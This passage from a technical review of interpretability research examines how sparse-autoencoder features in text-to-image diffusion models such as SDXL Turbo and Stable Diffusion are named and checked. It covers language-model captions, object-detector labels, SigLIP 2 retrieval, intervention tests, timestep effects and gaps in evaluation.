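Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained dictionaries on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can make an image in one to four steps. For one block, which mainly controls composition, they used the vision-language model GPT-4o to name the features. For each feature, GPT-4o received images in which it was inactive, images in which it was increasingly active, and the five images in which it was most active, with the inactive regions masked. The captions range from "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" to the vaguer "Concept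 of containment or organized enclosure". GPT-4o's captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, which leaves 15,360 of the 20,480 features without a usable name.

Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models because these can get the positions and numbers of objects wrong. They generated 40,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an image tagger, an object detector and a segmenter to name and outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if its active area had an IoU above 0.5 with the object's outline, so one feature could collect several names. This is dissection with a much larger label set. The 0.5 cut-off isn't comparable with the 0.04 or 0.05 in the GAN papers, because Tinaz and colleagues scaled each activation map to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.1 as active, so the active area can be as large as the object.

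The newest of the three, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, doesn't write names at all. A user types a phrase, and the method returns the feature that fits it best. For each feature $i$, it takes the 64 image patches $P_{ij}$ that activate the feature most, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text as CLIP does, converts each patch into a list of numbers $E(P_{ij})$. The method then averages these lists, weighted by the activations $a_{ij}$:

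$$v_i \propto \sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij}) \qquad\qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\; r^\top v_i$$

In the second formula, $r$ represents the phrase. A search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses of any colour, so Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting SigLIP 2's numbers for "dress" from those for "red dress", which leaves mostly the colour.

### Does changing a feature confirm its name?

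Surkov and colleagues tested the captions by giving SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, switching off every other feature in the block and switching on one. The average CLIP similarity between the resulting image and the feature's caption was 0.19. It was 0.12 between captions and random images, 0.21 between captions and images that strongly activate the feature, and 0.25 between captions and images generated from the captions themselves. GPT-4o never saw the empty-prompt images, and no prompt could have supplied the concept. The result is therefore good evidence that the captions are right on average, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

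They also tested whether the features are active for prompts that match their captions. For the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images, compared with 6% for random prompts. Some of the misses may come from imprecise captions.

Tinaz and colleagues tested names by using them to select features. To put a dog in the top left of an image, they took every feature with "dog" on its list, strengthened these features in that quarter and suppressed them elsewhere. Across ten objects, when they intervened early in generation, the object ended up in the intended quarter 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the published illustration, the prompt already asks for the object, so the test shows that the named features can control where an object appears, but not that they can produce one.

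Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on diffusion transformers, which have largely replaced U-Nets in newer models. The tests covered 100 concepts, such as a wooden table, in ten contexts each. Some prompts left the attribute open, and others asked for a conflicting one. In each test, they added a single retrieved feature inside the object's outline and used SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer that region moved to the concept phrase. The best dictionaries achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from a reference method that could use the model's activations for the finished target image.

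Those percentages probably overstate how well the features work. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, and for each test they reported the intervention strength with the highest score. Even a random feature would tend to show some gain under that rule, and the main comparison doesn't include one. But the choice of feature clearly matters, because subtracting the general term from the query increased the average gain for all 15 dictionaries in all three models tested, under the same scoring rule.

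The subtraction did not consistently reduce unwanted changes outside the object. Xu and colleagues suggest a reason that applies to every sparse autoencoder. The encoder determines what activates a feature, and the decoder determines what the feature adds to the image. Researchers usually name a feature after what activates it, but an intervention tests what it adds. A feature that activates on red dresses could add red everywhere, or something that usually accompanies red dresses.

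Guidance can hide a feature's effect, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the feature's name is wrong. Suppose a feature shifts the noise estimate by the same amount $\delta$ with and without the prompt. Adding it in both runs shifts the guided estimate by only $\delta$, because the difference between the runs, which guidance amplifies, stays the same. Adding it only in the run with the prompt gives a shift of $w\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run gives $(2w-1)\delta$. At $w = 7.5$, a typical setting, these shifts are 1, 7.5 and 14 times $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues saw this with a "tiger texture" feature in the larger model SDXL. Adding the feature in both runs produced no visible stripes, even at double strength, but adding it only in the run with the prompt did.

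### Does a name hold at every step?

The evidence seems to conflict. Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on one-step generation, but they also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and SDXL's 20-step process, and mostly the same features stayed active from one step to the next. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) similarly reports that different artists' styles form separate clusters in the bottleneck features at several noise levels.

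Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of generation, and found that the effect of changing a feature depends strongly on the step at which it is changed.

| Stage of the intervention | Object moved to the intended quarter | Image moved closer to the intended style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

The style figures count any increase in CLIP similarity as a success, however small, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time. Style edits made early in generation mostly rearranged the picture, and those made in the final stage changed only fine texture.

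These results are compatible with those of Surkov and colleagues, because a feature can be active at every step and still have a different effect at each one. By the middle of image generation, a dog's position is already set, so a "dog" feature no longer determines it. In one example, strengthening a "book" feature halfway through turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the book already there.

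Part of the difference may come from the experiment itself, because the strength of the object edits was set to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. But the middle edits already distorted the image at 400, so raising the strength might only have damaged it further.

Names also become more precise as generation proceeds. At the first step, Tinaz and colleagues could already predict where the prompt's objects would appear with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable. The average similarity between the words on a feature's list and their common centre was 0.59 at that step and 0.66 at the last. A feature that covers a whole church at one step may later leave out the doors and windows, which other features then represent.

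Separate dictionaries make it hard to follow this process, since feature 200 at one step has no connection to feature 200 at another. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained one dictionary on whole sequences of six steps from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of what a layer contains at one step carries over to the next: a linear formula predicted 67% of the variance of the later activations. They therefore kept only the part that the formula missed,

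$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at step $i$. A feature then marks the moment at which something new enters the image. In this dictionary, 64% of the features acted mainly at one transition between steps, compared with 4% when the same kind of autoencoder learned from the raw sequences.

Yeung and colleagues tested the timing by switching the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the step correctly in 60% of 1,160 cases. Using the raw sequences, they did so in 25%, no better than chance. The result shows when the features act, but the researchers leave the features' meaning and causal role open. The five features also didn't indicate the kind of edit.

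### What a dictionary leaves out

A list of features, like a list of object classes, is incomplete. With 20 features active at a time, Tinaz and colleagues' dictionaries for the prompted bottleneck explained 57% to 63% of the variance in its activations. No feature captures the rest, so it goes unlabelled.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. Xu and colleagues compared 150 autoencoders, one of which explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough different images for a search, which needed 64. That requirement also excludes features for rare things, which may be clear to a person.

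Some features are active in a fixed part of the frame, such as a corner or an edge, whatever the image shows. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these are by-products of training, because when an image needs fewer than $k$ meaningful features, the autoencoder may use the remaining places for anything that reduces the error. Bau and colleagues also found units tied to position in a GAN, so using a dictionary doesn't remove the need to check for them.

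### Where labels return, and which checks are missing

Human labels played no part in the autoencoders' loss, but they return in naming the features, choosing which to test and judging the result.

| Study | Source of the names | Choice of what to test | Judge of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | A classifier trained on CelebA | Five facial attributes | CLIP |
| Surkov and colleagues | GPT-4o | The one block with usable captions | CLIP |
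| Tinaz and colleagues, objects | A tagger, a detector and a segmenter | Ten common objects | A segmenter that takes text |
| Tinaz and colleagues, styles | Word lists and inspection by eye | Three features per stage | CLIP |
| Xu and colleagues | SigLIP 2 | The best match to each of 100 concepts | SigLIP 2 |

Hand-picked examples can make a dictionary of features look better than it is. To guard against this, Surkov and colleagues also publish the captions of the first and last ten features by number. The numbering is arbitrary, so these amount to a random sample.

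Insertion has carried over to diffusion models best of the checks developed for GANs. All four studies in the table added a direction or feature and measured the effect, but only Tinaz and colleagues named features by their overlap with outlined objects.

Comparisons with single units are rarer. Surkov and colleagues measured the similarity among images that activate the same feature or neuron, again with CLIP. In the composition block, the average was 0.76 for dictionary features and 0.65 for single neurons, compared with 0.57 for random images. In the bottleneck, it was 0.70 for dictionary features and 0.67 for single neurons, so the dictionary was much less of an improvement there.

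Ablation is the weaker part of this work. Surkov and colleagues transferred features between pairs of images to make nine kinds of edit, and dictionary features beat the alternatives on every kind except deleting an object. Often the object moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. Tinaz and colleagues suppressed features outside the chosen quarter, but their printed formula subtracts one copy of each feature's vector regardless of the feature's value, so it fully cancels a feature only where that value was exactly 1. Skip connections can also carry information past the intervention, so an object may survive even if the ablated feature was relevant to it.

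The human check of a whole layer revealed the most about the GAN label set, but none of these studies repeated it. The procedure for estimating a GAN label set's coverage would also work on a random sample of dictionary features, as long as the people describing them don't see the prompts. Researchers should then test each description by inserting the feature early, midway and late in generation, with an empty prompt.
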